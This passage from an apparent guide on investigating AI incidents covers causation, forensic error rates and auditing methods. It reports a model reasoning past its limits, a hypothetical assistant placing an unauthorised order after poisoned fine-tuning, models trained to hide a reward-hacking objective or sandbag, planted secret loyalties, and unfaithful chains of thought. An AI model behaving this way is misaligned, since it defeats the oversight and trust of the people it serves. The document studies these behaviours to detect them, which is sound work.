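Once investigators have established that Mythos 5 tends to reason its way past its limits, they can ask how it came to do so. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed questions that investigations of the most serious incidents should answer, according to a summary in The Decoder. Some concern which models took part in the misbehaviour, under what conditions and safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Others concern where the behaviour came from, including whether particular runs of reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results) strengthened it, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause.

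An investigator can approach the first group of questions with transcripts and a working copy of the model. Questions about origin also require the training data and records. METR wants investigators to be able to search the data with AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests retraining the model without parts of the data. The Hugging Face investigation did not take these steps because the earlier incidents in OpenAI's training runs were outside its scope.

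Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in its own training data, going back to the Claude 4 models, and found no single root cause. It did find biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise as training went on, which suggests that the rewards were not directly encouraging it. Adding more training exercises aimed at alignment reduced the biased reasoning. That result helps in choosing a fix but does not identify the cause. METR is now investigating the same incidents under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks, and has said that a full investigation of this kind could take months.

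## Linking the behaviour to the injury and wording the finding

Replays may show why the financial assistant recommended the fraudulent product, but they can't show what a client would have done without the recommendation, so investigators need other evidence to connect the system's behaviour to the injury.

### But-for causes and contributing factors

A but-for cause is one without which the harm would not have happened. The assistant's unauthorised order is a but-for cause, because without it the client's money would have stayed in the account. The client's decision to join the firm is also one, so an investigation has to pick out the causes that someone could reasonably have controlled.

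The but-for test fails when two causes would each have been enough to produce the harm, as does removing one line of a prompt at a time. If the assistant's advice and a friend's would each have persuaded a client to buy the product, neither is a but-for cause. California's courts, which are hearing many of the lawsuits over chatbots, ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Conduct usually doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it, but the courts make an exception when two causes were each sufficient.

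A contributing factor makes harm more likely or worse without being sufficient to cause it. For example, a transaction check that never prompts the client to confirm an order lets a bad order through, but does not move any money itself.

### General and specific causation

In cases about toxic substances, courts separate general causation (can this substance cause this injury?) from specific causation (did it do so in this person?). Asbestos can cause lung cancer, for example, but a shipyard worker who smoked for 40 years might have developed the disease without it.

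Lawsuits over software now raise the same two questions. In September 2025 a Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, let 10 of the plaintiffs' 11 experts on general causation testify that social media can harm young users (Bronstad, 2025, *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs' Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*). Kuhl found their methods reliable enough for a jury to hear their testimony, which is a lower standard than finding that the experts are right. The claims also had to concern the platforms' design and operation, because US law shields platforms from liability for content that other people post (Mekelburg, *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*).

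General causation is harder to establish for chatbots and suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of those people were probably in distress before they opened the app, so a higher suicide rate among heavy users would not show that the chatbot was responsible.

A better comparison would use changes that users did not choose, such as a model update. At the US suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 people a year, about 12 in every million users would die by suicide each month. If an update doubled that rate, researchers would probably notice within a month or two, but a rise of a fifth would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. They would also need to link usage records to death records, which raises privacy problems.

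### Why a doubled risk is often the threshold

In most US civil cases, a plaintiff must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. The excess fraction calculated for the replays equals $(RR-1)/RR$, where $RR$ is the risk ratio, so it exceeds one half when the ratio exceeds 2. In 1995 a federal appeals court therefore required families who blamed birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, to show that it more than doubled the risk. Three years earlier, New Jersey's highest court had declined to treat 2 as a fixed threshold in an asbestos case with a ratio of about 1.5.

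The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins object that the formula, like the replays, gives only a minimum, even when the study behind it is perfect. Suppose that over ten years an injury affects 10 in every 1,000 unexposed people and 15 in every 1,000 exposed people. The ratio is 1.5 and the formula gives 33%. But the exposure may also have brought the injury forward by several years in the 10 exposed people who would have been injured anyway. It would then have harmed all 15, and the true figure would be 100%. The study's totals would be the same in either case.

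A ratio is also an average, so it may be far too low for a vulnerable 14-year-old and too high for most adults. A strict threshold also produces strange results across many cases. If a product raises a risk by 90%, it is responsible for nearly half of the injuries among its users, but none of those users could recover damages.

These are good reasons not to treat a ratio of 2 as a pass mark. The ratio is still a sensible starting point, which investigators can adjust up or down using evidence about the individual.

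### Harm that passes through a person's own decision

Suppose that 60 of 1,000 clients who received the assistant's recommendation bought the fraudulent product, compared with 20 of 1,000 similar clients who did not receive it. The ratio is 3, so there is at least a 67% chance that a given buyer who received the recommendation would not have bought the product without it. The approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.8 to 4.9, so even this result does not rule out a true ratio below the threshold of 2. The ratio could also overstate the recommendation's effect if the assistant tended to recommend the product to clients who had already shown an interest in it.

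Uncertainty also builds up along the chain. The replays gave a 92% chance that the assistant would not have misbehaved without the suspect document. If the two links are independent, the chance that the document led to this client's purchase is about 0.92 × 0.67, or 61%. Two links at 70% each would give 49%, so an investigator could show that each link was more likely than not without showing that the whole chain was.

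Suicide cases face an older legal obstacle, because courts traditionally treated a person's decision to die as breaking the chain of causation, with exceptions such as deaths in custody. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter over the death of her boyfriend, Conrad Roy. The judge relied on a phone call in which Carter told Roy to resume the attempt after he had abandoned it. He did not hold that her many messages encouraging suicide had caused the death. Nobody had recorded the call, and the main evidence for it was a message that Carter later sent to a friend.

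An examiner reading a chat log should look for similar turning points, where the person hesitated or wanted help, and check what the system did next.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they said in their complaint that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages, and that ChatGPT had mentioned it 1,275 times. They also allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and helped him plan.

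OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he used it. It argued that a full reading of the chats shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (company filing, in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that he had also written that he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

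The two sides' counts are weak evidence about causation. A message that refers someone to a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, so some messages may appear in both totals. The timing and context of the referrals matter more. The *First Amended Complaint* by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, describes an exchange in which Adam wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. If the full log confirms this, the exchange is much stronger evidence than any total, because the outcome might have changed at that point.

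The lawyers also allege that OpenAI weakened its safeguards in February 2025, after which Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day to about 300. The change may have drawn him in, or his condition may have been getting worse for other reasons. OpenAI could run his messages through the earlier configuration to see whether the replies would have been safer, but this would not show what he would have done after reading them.

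His earlier suicidal thoughts do not rule out ChatGPT as a cause. They raise the chance that he would have died without ChatGPT, but they may also have made him more susceptible to what he read. OpenAI also argues, according to Gizmodo, that he broke its terms of use. That argument concerns who is responsible and has little bearing on what caused the death.

Outsiders cannot settle much of this because OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, according to aggregoctt's *OpenAI says teen violated TOS using ChatGPT to plan his suicide*. Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among the cases for coordination in San Francisco. By 1 December 2026, the group included 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would make it subject to strict liability for defects, or a service, as OpenAI maintains (The San Francisco Focal's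 *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)). Even if the families establish that it is a product, they will still have to prove causation.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the maker of the companion app Character.AI in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In their last exchange, a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones* asked him to "come home", and he died moments later. His mother reads this as encouragement. But neither Sewell nor the chatbot mentioned death in that exchange, and when he spoke of suicide in an earlier conversation, the chatbot told him not to take his own life.

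The company said the user had rewritten some of the chatbot's most sexually explicit messages himself, which the app allowed. A log from such an app is therefore unreliable evidence of what the model wrote unless it records edits.

No court tested these readings. The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claims and that the app was not a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and she treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as an alleged lack of age checks. A ruling like this assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the plaintiffs dismissed the case for good on 15 October (Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*). The docket does not include the settlement terms.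 Character.AI had declared bankruptcy that week, after several suits over the deaths of minors (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

As of late October, Moen had found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. The next rulings may not settle causation. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as unfounded claims of safety. A state can often win a deceptive-claims case without proving that the product caused any particular death.

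### The psychological autopsy

Death investigators have a method for reconstructing a dead person's state of mind. Edwin Shneidman, Norman Farberow and Robert Litman developed the psychological autopsy in Los Angeles from the late 1950s, when the county's coroner wanted help with drug deaths that could have been accidents or suicides. Practice varies, but an examiner typically proceeds as follows:

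1. Collect the medical, police and autopsy records, and anything the person wrote.
2. Interview relatives, friends and doctors, usually some months after the death and with a fixed set of topics.
3. Reconstruct the person's history, recent losses, changes in behaviour and last days.
4. Assess how far the person intended to die, and have a second examiner review the evidence.
5. Report the conclusion along with any conflicts between the witnesses.

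Psychological autopsies do fairly well at diagnosis. In 1996 Thomas Kelly and John Mann compared them with diagnoses that clinicians had made while the people were alive. Agreement was 0.85 for the main psychiatric disorders and 0.65 for personality disorders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Heidi Hjelmeland and colleagues argued in 2012 that such diagnoses are unsound, because relatives cannot reliably answer detailed questions about someone else's inner life.

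Neither result concerns what led a particular person to act, and attempts to establish that have a worse record. In 1989 an explosion in a gun turret killed 47 sailors on the battleship USS *Iowa*. The US Navy concluded that one of the dead sailors had probably caused it deliberately, relying partly on an FBI reconstruction of his personality. Most of the psychologists who reviewed the FBI's work for Congress rejected its conclusion, and engineers showed that loading the gunpowder too forcefully could have set it off. The Navy later apologised to the sailor's family. Investigators of AI incidents should therefore test the technical explanations before they attribute a death to the victim's psychology.

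A 2003 review by Jonathan Cavanagh and colleagues found a mental disorder in a median of 91% of suicides studied this way, against 27% of comparison subjects. Because nearly everyone who died had a disorder, finding one is weak evidence against another cause.

Chat logs could improve the method considerably. Relatives' memories change after a death, and a lawsuit gives them a reason to remember selectively, whereas a log records the person's own words with dates. But the chatbot may have shaped those words. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, has also sued OpenAI, and his complaint alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted. An examiner can check whether the person or the chatbot raised each idea first, and whether the idea also appears in the person's diary or messages to friends.

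### Cause and manner on a death certificate

Once investigators have weighed the evidence, they have to word the result so that readers can see which claims they are making. The standard US death certificate does this in very little space. Part I lists a chain of causes, with the immediate cause at the top and the underlying cause, which started the chain, at the bottom. Part II lists conditions that contributed without belonging to the chain. A typical entry might be:

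| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part I, line a (immediate cause) | Blood clot in the lungs |
| Line b, due to | Blood clot in a leg vein |
| Line c, due to | Broken hip |
| Line d, due to (underlying cause) | Fall at home |
| Part II (contributing conditions) | Osteoporosis |
| Manner of death | Accident |

The certifier also estimates how long before death each condition in the chain began. The certifier judges the manner of death separately, choosing from natural, accident, suicide, homicide, pending investigation and "could not be determined". Homicide here means that another person's deliberate act caused the death, whether or not it was a crime. The National Association of Medical Examiners advises certifiers to choose "undetermined" when the evidence for one manner is no more compelling than the evidence for another.

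A report on an AI incident could use the same layout, with "attack", "malfunction", "misuse", "working as designed" and "undetermined" as the possible manners. But the death certificate has no place to state confidence, so a certain cause and a best guess look the same. Its manner of death also doesn't record outside influence, so "suicide" is compatible with either side's account in Raine.

### The Tempe crash

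On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, published its findings in 2019. Its timeline includes these events:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
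| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing; each change discards her earlier movements, so the software does not predict that she will cross the car's path |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an imminent collision, but its design delays emergency action for one second |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 | The safety operator takes the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles an hour |

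The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to guard against their overreliance on automation, all of which it attributed to an "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

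The probable cause does not mention the software, although it had more than five seconds to respond. The board reasoned that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, but better software would probably have done so too. When Uber ran a later version on the recorded sensor data, the software identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking about half a second later. Both failures pass the but-for test, so ranking one above the other reflects a judgement about whose job it was to prevent the crash. That judgement is defensible, but someone who read only the probable cause would not learn that the software had also failed. A finding about an AI system should set out the technical mechanism separately and give the reasons for any ranking of causes.

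### Likelihood ratios and verbal scales

Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that AI forensics has no agreed vocabulary for uncertainty. Forensic scientists often use the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a piece of evidence $E$ is under two competing explanations:

$$LR = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}.$$

Suppose $H_1$ is that a client bought the fraudulent product because of the assistant's advice, and $H_2$ is that the client would have bought it anyway. The client's browser history shows that they first searched for the product two minutes after the assistant recommended it. If 60% of clients would do this under $H_1$ and 5% under $H_2$, the likelihood ratio is 12.

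Multiplying the ratio by the odds before this evidence gives the odds after it. The purchase figures gave a chance of 67%, or odds of 2 to 1, which now become 24 to 1, or 96%. A friend had emailed another client a week earlier to recommend the product. If 5% of the first group and 50% of the second group would have such an email, the ratio is 0.1, and this client's odds fall to 0.2 to 1, or about 17%.

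A 2015 guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes translates likelihood ratios into words. A ratio between 2 and 10 gives "weak support" for an explanation, 10 to 100 "moderate support" and 1,000 to 10,000 "strong support". Readers easily mistake these phrases for the probability of the explanation, but an unlikely explanation may still be unlikely after it receives moderate support. In experiments by Kristy Martire and colleagues, some people even took weak support for guilt as a reason to doubt it, so an examiner should give the number as well as the phrase.

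The numbers also need a source. DNA analysts can use population databases to estimate how common a genetic profile is, but nobody has comparable data on how clients behave after advice from an AI system. The 60% and 5% above are assumptions, and an honest examiner would say so in the report and show how the answer changes with other values.

### Wording the financial-assistant finding

In the draft below, "high" confidence means the examiner considers a claim at least 90% likely to be true, and "medium" means 60% to 90%. "Undetermined" means the evidence does not favour one answer clearly enough. The details in the draft are invented.

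| Claim | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At 14:07 UTC on 2 March, the assistant placed a $3,000 order that the client had not approved | The firm's log matches the bank's record; the transcript contains no approval | High |
| The order caused the client's $3,000 loss | The client made no decision between the order and the loss | High |
| A false document and poisoned fine-tuning examples together produced the behaviour | Harm in 12% of replays with both, and in 1% to 1.5% without either one | Medium: nobody can prove that the preserved weights are the version that placed the order |
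| The transaction check contributed | It ran as configured, and its settings did not require the client's confirmation | High |
| The assistant's advice increased purchases of the product | 6% of clients who received the advice bought it, against 2% of similar clients | Medium: the groups may differ in other ways |
| The advice caused client A's purchase | First search two minutes after the recommendation | Medium: the likelihood ratio rests on assumed rates |
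| The advice did not cause client B's purchase | A friend's earlier recommendation | Medium, for the same reason |
| Who planted the document and the examples | The edit history identifies a shared account | Undetermined |

The draft grades the poisoned fine-tuning lower than Dehghantanha and Homayoun do, because access to a model does not prove that it is the right one. The summary at the top of the report could then read:

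> The assistant's unauthorised order on 2 March caused the client's loss of $3,000. A false document in the retrieval store and poisoned fine-tuning examples probably combined to cause the order. The transaction check contributed, because its settings did not require the client's confirmation. The investigators could not determine who planted the document or the examples.

The examiner can say more about the clients who bought the product themselves as a group than about most of them individually. If the comparison is fair, about 20 of the 60 buyers would have bought the product anyway, so the advice accounts for at least 40 of the purchases. A regulator could use that figure to set the total compensation the firm must pay, even if nobody can identify which purchases the advice caused.

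## Measuring how often the methods are wrong

The "high"-confidence claims in a report like the financial assistant's should be true at least nine times out of ten. To check whether they are, someone has to test examiners on cases with known answers and count their mistakes. For most of the twentieth century, crime laboratories tested very few of their methods this way.

### Why experience is not enough

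Fingerprint examiners seldom learn from casework which of their conclusions were wrong, so experience teaches them little about their accuracy. When a jury convicts after a reported match, the verdict seems to confirm the match, but the jury may have relied on it. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* recounts that examiners sometimes called their method "infallible" in experienced hands.

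Daniel Murrie and colleagues asked 183 forensic examiners about error rates. According to *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*, some said a false positive, such as matching a suspect to someone else's fingerprint, was impossible. Others put the rate for pattern evidence as high as 1 in 2. 79% could not name a source for their estimate.

A method can also rest on a sensible principle and still be unreliable. Hairs from different people often look different under a microscope, but an examiner cannot infer from that how often they look the same. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a review by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), reports that FBI researchers used DNA to check 80 cases in which the FBI's laboratory had found hairs indistinguishable. In 9 of them (11%), the hairs came from different people.

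### The 2009 and 2016 reviews

In 2009 the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, published a review of forensic science that Congress had requested. The council found that much of the forensic evidence in criminal trials, including bitemarks and firearm comparisons, came from methods whose error rates nobody had properly measured. It attributed this to problems across the field rather than to a few bad analysts. Laboratories followed different standards, training was often inadequate, and little published research tested whether many of the methods worked.

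According to PCAST, a method has foundational validity if studies show that it is repeatable (the same examiner reaches the same answer again), reproducible (different examiners agree) and accurate, at measured levels that suit its use. A court also needs to know that the examiner can apply the method reliably and did so in the case, which PCAST calls validity as applied.

For a method that depends on judgement, PCAST required at least two "black-box" studies, in which many examiners work through many test cases and researchers count the errors. The black box here is the examiner's mind, not the AI model. PCAST did not accept experience or accreditation as a substitute for these studies.

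| Method | False positives: best estimate (upper confidence limit) | Foundationally valid in 2016? |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture of two | Chance matches extremely rare; laboratory mistakes much more likely | Yes |
| Fingerprints | 1 in 604 (1 in 306) in one study; 1 in 24 (1 in 18) in another | Yes, but with a substantial error rate |
| Firearms | 1 in 66 (1 in 46) in the only suitable study | Not yet |
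| Bitemarks | Typically above 1 in 10 | No |
| Matching a print to a particular shoe | No suitable study | No |

PCAST also found that many older firearms studies understated the false positive rate by at least 100-fold because they were poorly designed. A common flaw was the closed set, in which the true source is always among the options, so an examiner can pick the closest match without deciding whether there is a match at all. A study of AI forensics would have the same flaw if every system in it had a hidden fault.

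### Fingerprints and hair

The study behind the figure of 1 in 604 is a good model. In 2011 Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave each of 169 fingerprint examiners about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744, some of them difficult. The researchers knew that 520 of the pairs came from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. For each usable pair, the examiner could report an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result.

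The examiners made 6 false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, or about 0.15%. They were much more likely to miss a true match, wrongly excluding 7.5% of the pairs that came from the same finger. Most examiners (85%) made at least one such mistake. PCAST's rate of false identifications is slightly higher because it left out the inconclusive answers, which reduced the 4,083 comparisons to 3,628.

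No two examiners made the same false identification. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* found that when examiners were retested later, they repeated none of 4 false identifications but 30% of their false exclusions. A second examiner who doesn't know the first one's answer should therefore catch most false identifications. But everyone in these studies had volunteered and knew they were being tested, so errors may be more common in ordinary casework.

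In April 2015, the FBI and the Justice Department reported findings from more than 3,000 cases they were reviewing, in which FBI examiners had compared hairs under a microscope. In 268 trials an examiner's testimony had helped to incriminate the defendant, and in 257 of these (96%) it included statements that the science did not support. Some examiners said that a hair could have come from only one person, or gave a probability without data to support it. Others cited the number of hairs they had compared in their careers as a reason to believe their testimony. Thirty-three of the defendants in these 257 cases had been sentenced to death.

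The 96% is the rate of overstated testimony. The DNA check gives a better idea of how often the matches themselves were wrong. An examiner can overstate even a correct result, so an AI incident report needs limits on its wording even if its methods work well. Under PCAST's rule, an expert whose method has a false positive rate of 1 in 50 should not imply a lower rate.

### The practitioners' replies

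The American Congress of Forensic Science Laboratories (2016) complained that PCAST had portrayed commonly used disciplines unfavourably, and the National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents prosecutors, attacked the report's logic. The FBI (2016) agreed that forensic science needs high standards but objected that PCAST had made up its own criteria and overlooked studies that met them. PCAST (2017) replied in an addendum that it had asked the Justice Department for these studies and that the department had none to add.

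Practitioners had a stronger objection, which was that the studies were unrealistic. No study can include a perfectly representative sample of prints, examiners and laboratory procedures, partly because laboratories differ so much. That is a reason to describe a study's limits, but even an imperfect measurement is more informative than an examiner's confidence.

The criticism also led to more research. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) had 173 volunteers make 8,640 comparisons. The false positive rate was 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases, with upper 95% limits of 1.42% and 1.57%. A small number of examiners made most of the errors. This is the second firearms study that PCAST wanted, though all three researchers worked for the FBI's laboratory. For palm prints, the *Interpol review of fingermarks and other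 body impressions 2019* describes a study in which 226 examiners had a false positive rate of 0.7% and a false negative rate of 9.5%.

Researchers still disagree about how to count inconclusive answers. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022), 86 examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers and wrongly attributed 114 of them to the same person, a rate of 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, pointed out that the 3,713 decisions included 547 inconclusive answers. Without them, the rate is 3.6%. The handwriting study also counted only definite wrong answers as errors, so a wrong answer of "probably the same writer" did not add to the rate.

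*On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* treats validity as a matter of degree and separates research on examiners' decisions from research on supporting techniques, such as lifting prints from a surface. AI forensics needs the same separation because hashing can prove that nobody has altered a log, but it does not measure how often examiners draw the wrong conclusion from that log.

### Auditing games

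AI forensics has no study comparable to Ulery's. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that techniques for examining a large model's internals are often approximate, sensitive to assumptions and hard for others to reproduce. The nearest equivalents to black-box studies are auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in a model and others try to find it.

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known test of whether investigators can find an objective planted in a model. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the software that scores a model's answers during training. The model learned from invented documents that reward models had 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. It then catered to these biases and hid that it was doing so. Four teams looked for the hidden objective, knowing that it existed but not what it was.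 The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not.

This suggests that access matters, but three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29% (exact 95% interval). The fourth team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. The game used only one model, which had a hidden objective, so it could not measure how often such teams would report a hidden objective in a model without one.

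Later that year, Anthropic had AI agents audit the same model. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and a version that combined the findings of many parallel investigations found it in 42%. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published results from a game that did include normal models. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and another team could not reliably tell which ones. The most promising technique was to train each model briefly on a correct answer and see whether its scores rose, but this sometimes produced false positives because the scores of normal models rose too.

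AuditBench, published in 2026, is much larger, with 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, that it does not admit to when asked. An AI investigator did best with tools that only sent prompts to the model, although tools for reading the model's internals sometimes helped. Several tools that had worked well on their own did not improve the investigator's results, so researchers need to test the whole examination as well as its parts. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, which makes any single success rate hard to apply to a real incident.

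### Does the chain of thought reveal the reason?

Researchers have tested chains of thought by introducing a known influence on a model's answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged example questions so that the correct answer was always (A), which led models to choose (A) on later questions where it was wrong. The researchers read 426 explanations supporting these wrong answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

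In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked newer models the same question with and without a hint, such as a note attributing an answer to a Stanford professor. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

A chain of thought that does not mention a factor is weak evidence that the factor had no effect. Suppose a model fails to mention a hint 75% of the time when the hint changed its answer, and 100% of the time when it did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.75, so an examiner who initially put the chance that the hint changed the answer at 50% should lower it only to 43% after finding no mention of the hint.

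These hints were easy to follow without any written reasoning. When METR used hints that took several steps to work out, the models almost always wrote the steps down. Chains of thought should therefore explain a complicated attack more reliably than they explain why the financial assistant preferred one product to another, since that preference takes very little reasoning.

### Designing a validation study

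A study of examiners' accuracy on cases like the financial assistant's could work as follows:

1. One team builds 360 incidents, with 60 in each of six groups: software faults, bad instructions, malicious inputs, corrupted retrieval, poisoned fine-tuning data and no fault. In the last group, a correctly working model is simply wrong.
2. The team confirms each planted cause by removing it and replaying the incident. It replaces any case in which the harm continues at the same rate.
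3. Examiners receive the kind of incomplete records that a real investigator would have. They do not know how many cases have faults, and the organisers vary their level of access at random, so that the results show which access matters.
4. Two examiners work on each case separately. Each names a cause, reports no fault or answers "inconclusive", and states a level of confidence.
5. People who have not seen the answers sort the reports into these categories, and software scores them.

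The study should also include pairs of systems that do the same thing for different reasons, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes. The paper describes an experiment in which an agent has to repay a friend. One copy of the agent has a secret instruction to pay an account whose name differs from the friend's by one letter. The other copy does the job normally, and the researchers then edit its record so that the lookalike name appears throughout. Both records show a payment to the lookalike account, but an examiner should accuse only the first agent.

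The results should list inconclusive answers in a separate column. Suppose that in the 300 cases without poisoned data, examiners wrongly report poisoning in 6, correctly rule it out in 204 and answer "inconclusive" in 90. The false positive rate is 2% of all the cases, or 2.9% of the definite answers. The study should publish both figures, because an examiner could otherwise get a perfect score by answering "inconclusive" every time. The study should also include some extra cases from which the builders have removed the decisive evidence, so that "inconclusive" is the correct answer.

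### How many cases are enough

If a method's true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. When this chance is 5% or less, a test with no errors supports a rate below $p$ at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 5% takes 59 cases, because $0.95^{59} \approx 0.0485$, and supporting a rate below 1% takes 299. If the test finds any errors, supporting the same limit takes considerably more cases.

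| Errors observed | Cases needed to support a rate below 5% | Cases needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

For each cause, the proposed study has 60 cases with it and 300 without it. If the examiners missed none of the 60 cases of poisoned data, the result would support a miss rate below 5%. If they blamed poisoned data in none of the 300 cases without it, the result would support a false positive rate below 1%. If they found the poisoning in 54 of the 60 cases, the exact 95% confidence interval for their success rate would be 79% to 96%.

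These calculations assume that errors are independent, but a few examiners may make most of them, as happened in the firearms study. Suppose each examiner handles ten of the 300 cases, with a correlation of 0.1 between one examiner's errors. The 300 cases then carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, and finding no errors in them supports only the claim that the error rate is below 1.9%.

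At 40 hours per examination, two examiners per case would need 28,800 hours in total, or 18 investigator-years. AI analysts could reduce this time, but the measured error rate would then apply only to investigations that use them in the same way.

### What a positive result means

Even a fairly accurate method can be wrong about half the time when it reports a rare cause. Suppose that 1 incident in 20 comes from poisoned training data, and that a method detects 90% of these but also reports poisoning in 5% of the others. Among 1,000 incidents, it will correctly report poisoning in 45 of the 50 that have it and wrongly in about 47.5 of the other 950. The chance that a report of poisoning is right is

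$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 49\%.$$

Detecting every case of poisoning would raise the share of positive results that are correct to only 51%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 1% would raise it to 83%. Developers of forensic methods for rare causes should therefore work on false positives first. The original method's negative results are much more reliable than its positive ones, since only about 5 of 908 would be wrong.

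How often a positive result is right also depends on the starting rate. If other evidence makes poisoning as likely as not, the same positive result is right 95% of the time. But nobody knows how common each cause is among real incidents, so an examiner should show the calculation for several starting rates.

### Whether the results carry over

An error rate measured on fingerprints in 2011 is still relevant because fingerprints have not changed. The chain-of-thought results from 2025, however, concern models that developers have since replaced several times. The two models in Chen's study differed considerably, and newer ones may be better at recognising a test or may write down less of their reasoning.

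Error rates measured on planted faults may also be too low for natural ones, since the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested had helped only with planted behaviour. A validation study should therefore include some natural incidents whose causes engineers later confirmed by fixing them, such as the server bugs that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. There will be too few of these to give a precise error rate, but they could show whether the rate from planted cases is far too low.

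Repeating the whole study for every new model would take too long. Finding no errors in 59 new cases would support an error rate below 5%. With one examiner per case, this would take about a year and a half of one person's time. A provider could shorten the wait by preparing test versions with planted faults before it releases a model.

The examiner can also test a method on the system involved in the incident, much as toxicologists test theirs by adding alcohol to clean tissue. An examiner who found no sign of corrupted retrieval could plant a false document in a copy of the assistant's document store and have a colleague who doesn't know about it repeat the examination. If the colleague misses the document, the original negative result is weak evidence that retrieval was not corrupted. The same test for poisoned fine-tuning data would require the provider to make the copy.

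### What courts require

Until 1993, most US federal courts judged a method mainly by whether scientists in the relevant field generally accepted it. That year, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, one of the Bendectin cases, the Supreme Court told trial judges to assess reliability themselves. They can consider whether the method has been tested, its error rate, peer review, general acceptance and the standards that control its use, and no single factor is decisive. In 1999 the court extended this approach to experts who rely on technical skill or experience.

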